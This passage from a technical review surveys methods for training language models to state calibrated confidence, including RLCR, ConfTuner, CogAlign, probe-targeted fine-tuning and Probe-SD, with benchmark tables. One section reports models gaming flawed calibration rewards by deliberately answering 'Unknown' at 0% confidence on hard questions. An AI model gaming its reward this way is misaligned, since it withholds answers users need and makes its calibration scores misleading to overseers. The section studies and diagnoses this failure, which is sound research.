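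The results on mathematics were more mixed. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR matched the separate classifier's ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the classifier. Damani and colleagues closed the AUROC gap by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. However, this reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without this first stage and 47.8% for the untrained model.

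In theory, the calibration term in RLCR's reward does not reduce accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, reran the method on the same collection of mathematics problems and found that the loss in accuracy depends on the model. Compared with training on correctness alone, accuracy on mathematics fell by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, by 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by more than 7 points (59.5% to 52.1%) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The Llama model also improved the most in ranking, from an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.80. Lee and Lee recovered more than half of the lost accuracy with a modified reward, which also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning and penalizes it if that confidence is high when the answer is wrong.

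### Labels from several sampled answers

The CogAlign experiments use one training procedure to compare several confidence targets computed from sampled answers. Li and colleagues (not the ConfTuner group) sampled ten answers to each training question from TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday knowledge. They then used reinforcement learning to bring the model's stated confidence close to the target, with a small bonus for a right answer. As targets, they tried empirical accuracy, CogConf, which adjusts that accuracy for how scattered the wrong answers are, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. They also ran Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that applies a logarithmic scoring rule to single outcomes.

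| Training target | ECE, Llama-3-8B | AUROC, Llama-3-8B | ECE, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.265 | 0.594 | 0.273 | 0.610 |
| Single outcomes (Rewarding Doubt) | 0.098 | 0.621 | 0.153 | 0.627 |
| Empirical accuracy | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.148 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.115 | 0.620 | 0.154 | 0.656 |
| CogConf | 0.075 | 0.642 | 0.078 | 0.727 |

These are averages over the two familiar question sets. On both models, training on accuracy targets from ten graded samples gave almost the same ECE as training on single outcomes. CogConf had a lower ECE than either, and accuracy on the questions stayed about the same.

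It is hard to credit CogConf itself for that result, because its values are often above the model's accuracy and never below it, so a model that matched them perfectly would be overconfident. The advantage must therefore arise during training. Another of the paper's experiments supports this. Li and colleagues compared questions that the model always answered correctly with questions where all ten answers were wrong and widely scattered. On the first set both targets are 1. On the second, the accuracy target is 0 and CogConf is at most 0.05. Although the two targets are nearly the same on these questions, the model trained on CogConf gave average confidences of 9.1 and 5.4 out of 10, while the one trained on accuracy gave 8.1 and 6.9. Even the better model's average confidence was thus above 50% on questions it had never answered correctly. The paper attributes the wider difference between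 the sets to a clearer training signal, but the accuracy signal was just as clear on these questions. The tables have no error bars, so chance differences between training runs are hard to rule out.

On out-of-domain questions, CogConf's advantage over plain accuracy was small except on SportQA, a sports dataset. There it cut the ECE from 0.213 to 0.140 for Llama and from 0.184 to 0.049 for Mistral. The paper's claim that its Llama model beat every baseline out of domain is wrong for SportQA, where Rewarding Doubt had a lower ECE of 0.075.

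All of these methods measure success by correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly targeted inner uncertainty instead. They trained the model to state a confidence for each sentence that matches how consistently it would make the same claim in other sampled responses, whether or not the claim is true. Their reward also has smaller terms for accuracy, ordinary calibration and format.

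The new element is a second judgment, in which the model predicts after each training response what share of its stated confidences match its sample agreement. If a response is more faithful than the average for that question, the method multiplies its influence on training by 1 + Z, a factor between 1 and 2, where Z is 1 minus the squared error of the model's prediction. Responses that are both faithful and accurately self-assessed therefore count the most. Training used only 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The model helped choose them by scoring how well its own wording matched its confidence, and the method kept the questions with the highest and lowest scores.

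Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness on ten question sets, using a score where 1 means stated confidence matches sample agreement perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, with no loss of accuracy. The extra judgment made a large difference for Qwen. With ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA but as low as 0.20 on other sets, and its average of 0.51 was slightly worse than with no training. But Llama reached 0.77 with ordinary training.

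For Llama, the version with the extra judgment was more faithful than the version without it (0.84 versus 0.77) but had a worse Brier score (0.26 versus 0.20). Liu and colleagues regard a trade-off between faithfulness and factual calibration as inherent, and think which one to favour depends on the application. The study measured faithfulness against sample agreement, which is a measure of output behaviour, and did not examine hidden states, so it offers only limited evidence about internal signals.

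### Low-confidence examples are indispensable

Cacioli ran a small study on Gemma 3 4B that failed in its planned form, and the failure is more instructive than many of the successes. Cacioli preregistered the study, putting the procedure and the rules for judging it on public record before the evaluation data existed.

Cacioli took 2,000 TriviaQA questions, sampled ten answers to each and counted how many were right. The count set the confidence label: 5% for no right answers, 15% for one, 25% for two, and so on up to 95% for ten. Each training example contained the question, the model's most common answer and the label. The paper calls this signal "self-consistency", but in this report's terms it is empirical accuracy, not sample agreement, because it counts correct samples.

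The plan included a filter that kept a question only if the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn to repeat wrong answers. This filter ruined the experiment by leaving little variation in the confidence labels. Of the 2,000 questions, Gemma got 963 right in all ten attempts, 729 wrong in all ten, and 308 right in some attempts but not others. The filter removed 893 questions, including all of those labelled 5%. Nearly all of the remaining 1,107 had a label near 95%, so the easiest way for the model to fit the labels was to write 95% for every question.

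On 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, the share of the model's answers at the top of the confidence scale rose from 97.7% to 98.4%, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Under the preregistered rules, the verdict was "Stop".

Cacioli then removed the filter, kept everything else the same and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from the entropy of the model's first answer token and not far below the best probe's 0.837. A control run with the same questions and answers but shuffled labels reached only 0.501, although the model fitted those labels just as closely during training. The gain therefore depended on which question had which label and can't be explained by the model learning the format of the examples.

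This second run was not part of the registered plan and was done only once, on one small model. The improvement is large by either available figure, but the gap between the two figures is unexplained. The AUROCs in the table differ by 0.220, while the paper's text gives a gain of 0.168, with a 95% interval from 0.132 to 0.203.

The trained model almost always stated one of two confidence levels, writing 5% for 494 answers and 95% for 498. Of the answers it gave 95%, 77.1% were right, and of those it gave 5%, 22.3% were right. Both levels are about 17 or 18 points too extreme, which makes the ECE roughly 0.18. The model learned to sort its answers into two groups, much as its labels did, rather than to state graded confidence. Rescaling could change the two levels to 77% and 22% without changing the ranking.

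Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 points, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training examples do not explain the drop, since the filtered run, which had none, lost 7.6 points. Filtering also ruined the confidence labels. The drop in accuracy complicates the AUROC result because the trained model and the original model were judging different sets of answers. Cacioli suggests a cleaner design in which the model repeats its original answer word for word and learns only to add the confidence.

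Two other numbers in the paper are easy to misread. The first is an AUROC of 0.999 for predicting correctness on the test questions from the count of correct samples. Cacioli describes the trained confidence as recovering about three quarters of that signal, but computing the count requires the answer key, so nobody could use it on an ungraded question. The second is an apparent jump in accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that was not in the training data. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, which needed a different scoring script, and the script for the shuffled control could read only 66 of the control's 498 responses. The change in format is a more likely cause of the jump than new knowledge of exam subjects.

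A model can learn to state low confidence only from examples of low confidence, and for a question it always gets wrong, those examples must contain wrong answers. CalibSFT, the fine-tuning stage that Wang and colleagues run before reinforcement learning, addresses the concern behind Cacioli's filter by keeping wrong responses but training the model only on the confidence stated at the end of them. It trains on the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right. Balancing the label values also helps, because 61% of the raw labels were exactly 0 or 1, and training on those directly could have produced the same two-valued confidence as in Gemma.

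### How reinforcement learning fails

A training set can be built to include low confidence labels, but reinforcement learning uses answers the model itself writes, so a model that rarely states low confidence is slow to learn to do so. Wang and colleagues proved this and also observed it when training Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems. The ECE fell during training but the AUROC did not rise, and the model continued to use only a few different confidence values for each question. It had mostly shifted its usual confidence values to suit its average accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

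RLCR failed only in part, since it raised the average AUROC over eight mathematics benchmarks from 0.719 to 0.824. That gain is hard to reconcile with the flat curve during training. Starting from CalibSFT lowered the ECE of RLCR from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets from other subjects. It also raised AUROC, to 0.863 on mathematics and 0.713 on the other subjects. Wang and colleagues found that starting from CalibSFT improved all of these measures for each of the five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

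Fine-tuning with CalibSFT was not enough without reinforcement learning. The ECE on mathematics was 0.142, about as good as RLCR's, but the AUROC on other subjects dropped from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had learned a better spread of confidence values from the labels, but those values did not rank its answers properly outside mathematics.

Training with CalibSFT before RLCR did not reduce accuracy on other subjects (45.7%, compared with 44.0% for RLCR alone), whereas the first stage that Damani and colleagues tried did. One possible reason is that CalibSFT trains on the model's own responses, while the earlier attempt used analyses written by another model. No experiment has isolated the effect of this difference.

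Another way training can fail is that the model exploits the reward by deliberately giving wrong answers at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues had seen this clearly only on a toy task when the reward included a bonus for correctness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed it on ordinary question sets, also with this bonus, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

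One of their rewards is RLCR's with the squared penalty doubled. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right then earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, while a wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. It pays to give up on any question that the model would probably get wrong. With log loss in place of the squared penalty, giving up pays below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards on a version of HotpotQA in which some of the source passages were missing:

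| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR's reward with a doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model's number of right answers fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is consistent with the model selectively giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

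The theory did not reliably predict where this would happen. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, the doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model got right less than a third of the time, where giving up would usually have increased the reward. A hybrid of the squared and logarithmic penalties provably does not favor giving up, but it reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%.

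Calibration scores alone would not reveal this failure. A model that answers "Unknown" to every question with 0% confidence has perfect ECE and Brier scores, and its AUROC is undefined because it has no right answers to rank. Anyone who claims improved confidence should therefore also report accuracy, including accuracy on hard questions.

### Where a better number can come from

Training on outcomes improves stated confidence when the reward is sound and there are enough low-confidence examples. Cacioli's control with shuffled labels rules out the format of the examples as the cause of the improvement. ConfTuner's Llama model was trained only on percentages, but training also raised its average AUROC from 0.572 to 0.651 when Li and colleagues asked it for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, so it had learned more than which digits to write.

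One result from the ConfTuner experiments is a reason not to assume that the stated number draws on the model's own internal state. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to state a confidence in answers written by GPT-4o, a larger model from another company. Llama had only the question and the answer, with no access to GPT-4o's hidden states. Its numbers were still better than those GPT-4o stated for itself, with an average ECE of 0.097 compared with 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.628 compared with 0.595.

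A model trained on its own outcomes could work in the same way. When Li and colleagues had the trained Llama state its confidence before answering, the average AUROC fell only from 0.674 to 0.643. Most of its ability to rank answers was therefore available from the question alone. Cacioli raises the same possibility for Gemma, which may have learned surface features of the questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

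Li and colleagues also left Llama unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden state, using the same loss as ConfTuner. With a good starting point, the classifier's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.736, almost the same as ConfTuner's 0.738, but ConfTuner was somewhat better on average over all five datasets (0.674 against 0.656). They attribute this to training the whole model, which they say lets it preserve more information about confidence in the last hidden state. The comparison also leaves open whether ConfTuner's stated confidence matches the model's internal signal of correctness, because two scores can have the same AUROC and still disagree about which answers are doubtful. The hidden state also encodes the question, so a classifier can learn from the question's difficulty too.

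## Experiments that train on signals from inside the model

An internal signal can also be the training target. Researchers compute the signal from the model's activations or output probabilities, substitute it for the model's stated confidence in the training examples, and fine-tune the model to produce it. Anyone with access to the hidden states could use a probe directly, but most commercial services return only text. Once a model has learned to write the probe's score, users can read the score in its answers without running a probe.

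### Training towards the probability of the answer

The simplest internal signal is the probability the model gave to its own answer. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues used it in *Direct Confidence Alignment* (December 2025) to train three fairly small models: Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with a letter and a percentage. The researchers copied each response, replacing the stated percentage with the probability the model had assigned to its chosen letter. If a model wrote "B" and 95% but had given B a probability of 0.62, the copy would contain B and 62%. The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization to make the edited copy more likely relative to the original.

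Training used 9,348 pairs. The test was whether the two numbers agreed on 4,379 other questions from four datasets, two of which were not in the training data:

| Model | Rank correlation of the two numbers | Mean difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 → 0.42 | 10 → 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 → 0.13 | 23 → 49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 → 0.23 | 39 → 44 |

Only Gemma improved. Both of its scores were mostly between 90% and 100% before training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training partly reinforced this pattern. A uniform upward shift would not raise the rank correlation, so some of the improvement was probably real. However, two scores that stay near 100% can agree closely while carrying little information.

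In the other two models, training widened the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities. Mistral came to state between 40% and 50% for most questions, and Llama's stated confidence moved below 50%, while the token probabilities of both models rose. The type of training may partly explain the change in stated confidence. It rewards the model for making the edited copy more likely than the original, even if the number in the edited copy never becomes the one the model is most likely to write. The rise in token probabilities is a more general problem, because the labels were based on the model's token probabilities before training, and training then changed them. Even a model that had learned every label perfectly would misreport its new token probabilities.

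The models' answers also changed, although both copies in each pair contained the same letter. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 47% to 64%, and Mistral's on TruthfulQA fell from 33% to 21%.

Zhang and colleagues train a model's stated confidence to match its token probability, which they treat as a reference for the model's own uncertainty. They argue that this match makes the model more transparent. They state that calibration against accuracy is not their aim, so they don't report how well the trained confidence predicts correctness. They acknowledge that the method will be most useful when token probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence. Xi and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-14B. Averaged over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified, its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.695 and an AUROC of 0.586, compared with 0.542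 and 0.715 for its stated confidence. If Qwen had learned to state its token probabilities, its confidence would have become worse on both measures.

One remedy is to convert the signal to a probability before training on it. *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences* describes using held-out questions to map a model's initial uncertainty estimates to meaningful probabilities, then fine-tuning the model on examples that state those probabilities. This can correct the signal's scale but adds no information. A probe trained to predict correctness outputs a probability directly and can use thousands of the model's activation values.

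### Teaching eight models a probe's scores

Cacioli's Gemma study based its confidence labels on counts of right answers, which put about 85% of the questions at one end of the scale or the other. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) replaced the counts with continuous scores from a linear probe, which scores the model's answers from its hidden states. The method, probe-targeted confidence-calibrated supervised fine-tuning (PT-CSFT), uses LoRA to train the model to write these scores as its confidence.

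Cacioli's Gemma study added trainable matrices to all seven main weight matrices in each layer. PT-CSFT adapts only five: the attention key and output matrices, which affect how information moves between tokens, and the three matrices that process each token separately. It leaves the attention query and value matrices unchanged. The final matrix, which turns the last hidden state into token probabilities, is also unchanged, so any improvement must come from a change in that hidden state.

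Cacioli tested eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Before training, the models' average stated confidence ranged from about 95% to 99%. The probes had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88 on every model except Qwen 72B, which Cacioli treats as an outlier.

For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained confidence recovered between 91% and 115% of the probe's discrimination. The results were stable across training runs, with an AUROC over six random seeds per model of 0.836 ± 0.011 for Llama 8B, 0.801 ± 0.022 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 ± 0.017 for Mistral 7B. Cacioli attributes the original failure to routing, meaning that the information exists in the hidden states but hardly reaches the point where the model writes its confidence. Cacioli supports this interpretation by swapping activations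 at that point.

At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.797, but only when Cacioli took the confidence from the model's token probabilities instead of the number it wrote. The training brought the information as far as the output probabilities but did not get the model to state it. For example, the model might give the token "95" a probability of 0.99 for one answer, and for another give "95" a probability of 0.55 and "60" a probability of 0.45. If it always writes the most probable token, it states 95 both times, and a reader can't tell the two answers apart without seeing the probabilities.

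PT-CSFT also improves the ranking of confidence scores more than their scale. The reported ECE of 0.042 was measured after Platt scaling, which rescales scores using a two-parameter S-shaped curve fitted to answers of known correctness. Xi and colleagues likewise describe the method as focused on discrimination, not calibration.

### How a student can outdo its probe

A recovery of 115% is possible because a linear probe can miss some of the information in the model. The probe is only a weighted sum of one hidden state, at one layer and one token. The fine-tuned model, or *student*, can combine information from several layers and tokens before it writes its confidence. It can also smooth out errors in its labels. If the probe scores some answers slightly too high and others slightly too low, with no pattern the student can learn, the student will tend towards the average, which is closer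 to the truth.

A result from Xi and colleagues supports the first explanation. They trained Qwen3-14B with ConfTuner, which uses graded answers and no probe, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.769 on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 0.670 for their linear probe. This was a single training run on questions the model rarely gets right, so both figures are uncertain, but the gap suggests that the probe missed some information. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 256 units, was not consistently better than the linear one on the same hidden state, so the missing information is more likely to come from other layers or tokens than from a complicated pattern in that hidden state.

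Some of the excess may also come from something other than self-knowledge. Fine-tuning changes some of the answers, and a model whose correct and incorrect answers are easier to tell apart will get a higher AUROC. Sampling noise also affects the score. When Xi and colleagues scored the same Qwen probe on two batches of answers to the same three question sets, its average AUROC was 0.814 on one and 0.795 on the other.

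The percentage also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.55 before training and 0.84 afterwards, and the probe's is 0.80. Dividing 0.84 by 0.80 gives a recovery of 105%. Dividing the gain of 0.29 by the original gap of 0.25 gives 116%. By the first calculation, recovery was already 69% before training, when the stated confidence was barely better than guessing.

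### Probe-SD, step by step

Xi and colleagues call their method Probe-SD, short for probe-guided self-distillation. "Distillation" means training one model on the outputs of another, and here the outputs come from another version of the same model, with the confidence changed. The procedure for Qwen3-14B is as follows:

1. The model answers each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions 20 times, with more randomness in the sampling than at test time so that the answers vary.
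2. The probe scores all 300,000 responses, using the hidden state just before each answer.
3. For each question, the procedure goes through the responses in order, starting with the one whose score is closest to the question's average. It rejects any response whose reasoning contains several confidence numbers, or one that contradicts the final number.
4. It overwrites the stated confidence with the probe's score, both after the answer and wherever the reasoning mentions a confidence. Nothing else in the text changes.
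5. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rates from 1 to 5 how well the reasoning, its wording and the new number fit together. The first response to get a 5 goes into the training set, and the search moves on to the next question.
6. Xi and colleagues fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-14B, the version from before it was trained to reason and follow instructions, on 10,000 of these responses.

The response about the European City of Culture is one of the edited examples. The original gave York a confidence of 85 both in the reasoning and after the answer, and the edited version changes both numbers to 66. It keeps the wrong answer and the hedged wording, which fits 66 better than 85.

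Step 5 checks coherence because many edits do not fit so well. Training on a response that describes its answer as "definitely true" and then gives it 35% would teach the model to contradict itself. The instructions to Gemma cap the rating at 2 when confident wording comes with a score below 40, or uncertain wording with a score above 80. Gemma doesn't see the correct answer, so this step cannot favour responses because they are right.

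The filter in step 3 can still distort the training set. For the second model, Ministral-3-8B, only about 19% of responses with a probe score below 0.2 passed it. When Ministral's confidence is low, it tends to produce long reasoning that mentions several conflicting confidence numbers, and the filter removes those responses. This is a mild form of the problem that ruined Cacioli's first Gemma run, where a filter removed the low-confidence examples. When Xi and colleagues cut the set to 10,000 examples, they corrected for this by restoring the original mix of difficulty and of right and wrong answers. Ministral's average ECE over all four test sets was 0.105 with this correction, compared with 0.123 with a random cut. The correction made almost no difference for Qwen, where the filter had hardly changed the mix.

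Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a confidence written in two tokens accounts for only 0.2% of the terms in the loss. Xi and colleagues multiplied the loss on those tokens by three for Qwen. This wasn't necessary for Ministral because it writes its answer and confidence twice, once while reasoning and once at the end.

They also tested a question-level variant, Probe-SD-Q, in which every response gets the average probe score for its question over all 20 samples, so the responses York and Glasgow would get the same label. This discards the probe's information about individual answers, which was weak to begin with. On Qwen, the two kinds of label were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.987, because step 3 already favors responses close to the average. On Ministral, the correlation was 0.935.

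### What the training achieved

The table below shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The "other sets" are EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified, which were not used to train the probe or the student. The last row shows the original probe's results on the original model's answers.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
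| Stated, before training | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Stated, same training without new numbers | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Original probe | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

The second row shows that the improvement came from the new confidence values. That student was trained the same way on the model's own responses but kept the original confidence values, and its ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.522, almost as bad as before. Removing the extra weight on the confidence tokens only raised the ECE from 0.113 to 0.129.

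Starting from the base model was not essential either. A student that started from the reasoning model had an ECE of 0.135 on the other sets. It matched the original model's accuracy, 72.9% on TriviaQA and 25.8% on the others, even though its training examples included wrong answers such as York. In Cacioli's study, where the examples contained only a short answer and a label, Gemma 3 4B lost 7.5 points of accuracy. Training on the model's own full responses may have prevented a similar loss here, though the studies differ in many other ways. Ministral lost about two points on TriviaQA when started from its reasoning version. For both models, starting from the base version gave slightly higher accuracy than the original model had, and on Qwen the gain was about the same without the new confidence numbers. Xi and colleagues trace most of this gain to the student mentioning the correct answer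 more often while reasoning.

The comparison with ConfTuner is less favourable to the probe. ConfTuner had a somewhat higher ECE than Probe-SD on the unfamiliar sets, but it ranked answers better and had a lower Brier score (0.136 compared with 0.147). Both methods need graded answers. The two students also differ in more than their targets, since ConfTuner started from the reasoning model, trained a small number of added weights, and was trained only once. On this evidence, an internal signal is a good training target but not clearly better than plain outcomes.

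Probe-SD has a clearer advantage in keeping confidence consistent throughout a response. About a fifth of responses mention a confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end. The two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of such responses from the ConfTuner model, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD. In one typical ConfTuner response, the model reasoned that its confidence was "maybe around 60%" and then stated 20. ConfTuner trains only the final number, while Probe-SD changes both together.

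Xi and colleagues had also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, of 437 steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, even though accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They tuned these runs only lightly, but the result is what Wang and colleagues' analysis predicts for a model that almost never states a low number. Fine-tuning on written labels changed the same model's stated confidence within about 625 steps.

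### The gap that remains

On TriviaQA, Probe-SD-Q was as well calibrated as the probe that trained it. On the unfamiliar datasets, the original probe had a lower ECE (0.062) than both students, Probe-SD (0.113) and Probe-SD-Q (0.099). Probe-SD closed about 89% of the original difference in ECE and 85% of the difference in AUROC.

Ministral came closer to matching the probe. Its ECE on the unfamiliar sets fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with Probe-SD and to 0.089 with the variant, compared with 0.100 for the original probe. Its AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.783 with Probe-SD and to 0.789 with the variant, compared with 0.774 for the probe. By these figures, the variant recovered more than 100% of the probe's improvement on both measures. However, the probe in this comparison was an earlier choice than the one that produced the labels, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC are within the variation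 between batches.

To see where the student falls short, Xi and colleagues sorted 1,000 TriviaQA questions by the confidence the original Qwen model had stated and divided them into tenths. Five of the ten groups are shown here, along with a student that they trained on the original model's own stated confidence:

| Group, by original stated confidence | Original, stated | Original accuracy | Probe | Probe-SD student | Student trained on the original numbers |
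|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 68% | 14% | 19% | 30% | 76% |
| Second | 80% | 33% | 34% | 42% | 82% |
| Fourth | 91% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 91% |
| Seventh | 96% | 94% | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Highest tenth | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The student's stated confidence stayed high where the original model was usually right and dropped steeply where it was usually wrong, though not as far as the probe's estimate. In the lowest tenth, the probe's estimate was 5 points above the original model's accuracy, and the student's confidence was about 15 points above it. Part of that difference may reflect real knowledge, because the student answered slightly more questions correctly overall.

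The student is also overconfident on the same errors as the probe. Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure on MMLU, asking each test question with its options in four different orders. Overall, the Qwen student was at least as well calibrated as the probe, with an ECE of 0.023 compared with 0.030 on MMLU, and 0.058 compared with 0.089 on the harder MMLU-Pro. But on questions where the model chose the same wrong answer in nearly every attempt, whatever the order, the student's stated confidence averaged 69%, compared with 67% for the probe and 89% for the original model. Training on a probe's scores cannot be expected to correct errors to which the probe itself gives high scores.

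### Has the gap closed within one model?

All of these comparisons measure the student's stated confidence against a probe of the model it came from. The internal–verbal gap is a difference between two signals in the same model, so measuring it after training requires a new probe, fitted to the student's hidden states and scored on the student's answers. Xi and colleagues did not fit one, and their main student starts from different weights than the model the probe was fitted to. Cacioli mentions no refitted probe in the abstract of *Making LLMs Say What They Know* either, and the recovery figures there are fractions of the discrimination achieved by the probe that supplied the targets.

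Training may or may not have narrowed the gap between the student's stated confidence and its internal signals. On unfamiliar questions, the original Qwen model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.715 and the probe had 0.795, a gap of 0.08. The Probe-SD student's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.783. If a new probe fitted to the student also reached about 0.79, the student's stated confidence would reflect nearly everything a linear probe could find. If the new probe reached 0.86, the student's hidden states would have become more informative along with its stated confidence, and the gap would be about as wide as before.

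The second outcome is a real possibility because fine-tuning changes a model's internal signals as well as its output, as it did with the token probabilities of Mistral and Llama. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests a closely related prediction on Llama-3.1-8B: after training, a linear probe can more easily recover the model's evaluation of its own answers from the hidden states where the model reports its confidence. If this also holds for Probe-SD and PT-CSFT, comparisons with the old probe understate the gap that remains.

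The token at which the new probe reads the hidden state also matters. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines the hidden state at the confidence token of a model after calibration training. One analysis translates that state into the digits it favours, grouped into low, middle and high. Another plots the final layer's activations, coloured by the model's stated confidence. Such analyses can show how the stated number forms, but the hidden state at that token has to encode the number the model is about to write, so a probe fitted there could match the stated confidence simply by picking up that number.

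A fair test would use the position just before the answer, where Xi and colleagues placed their original probe. In about 24% of responses, the Probe-SD student has already mentioned a confidence in its reasoning by that point, so the test would have to score those responses separately.

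## Why a less accurate label can train a better-calibrated model

Fitting a probe takes thousands of graded answers, which could instead be used to calculate the model's empirical accuracy on each question and use that as the label. Xi and colleagues compared probe scores, empirical accuracy and sample agreement as labels in their Probe-SD pipeline, changing only the source of the confidence number between students. The "other sets" are again EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified.

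| Label | ECE, TriviaQA, Qwen | ECE, other sets, Qwen | AUROC, other sets, Qwen | ECE, other sets, Ministral | AUROC, other sets, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Sample agreement | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.169 | 0.722 |
| Probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.140 | 0.783 |
| Probe score, averaged over the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

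The probe's scores are further from the model's true accuracy than the share of sampled answers that were right. Xi and colleagues split the 20 sampled answers to each training question into two halves, computed both labels from one half, and compared them with the accuracy of the other half, correcting for sampling noise in that second half. On Qwen3-14B, the share of ten answers that were right had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average of ten probe scores.

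With a single answer, the two labels had about the same error, at 0.239 and 0.229. Using more answers removed most of the accuracy label's error but little of the probe label's, so the probe must make much the same mistake on every answer to a question. The probe's scores also cluster towards the middle. The model's accuracy was 95% or more on 57.5% of the questions, but the average probe score was that high on only 41.6%.

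### Swapping the ranking and the values

The accuracy and probe labels differ both in how they rank the training responses and in how they spread the numbers. Xi and colleagues separated the two differences on Qwen with hybrid labels. Four invented responses show the method:

| Response | Accuracy label | Probe label | Accuracy ranking, probe values | Probe ranking, accuracy values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
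| A | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The first hybrid keeps the order A, B, C, D from the accuracy labels and hands out the probe's four numbers in that order. The second does the reverse. They then trained a student on each set of labels, with three runs each:

| Ranking | Values | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Correlation with own training labels |
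|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 | 0.872 |
| Probe | Accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 | 0.903 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.920 |

Rescaling the accuracy labels to the probe's values, without changing their order, halved the ECE on TriviaQA but did not reduce it on the other sets. Like isotonic regression, it failed on questions much harder than the training set. Keeping the accuracy labels' original values but reordering them by the probe's ranking cut the ECE on the other sets from 0.228 to 0.145, closing about 70% of the gap to the student trained on pure probe labels. The ranges of the individual runs did not overlap, so chance differences between runs can't explain the result.

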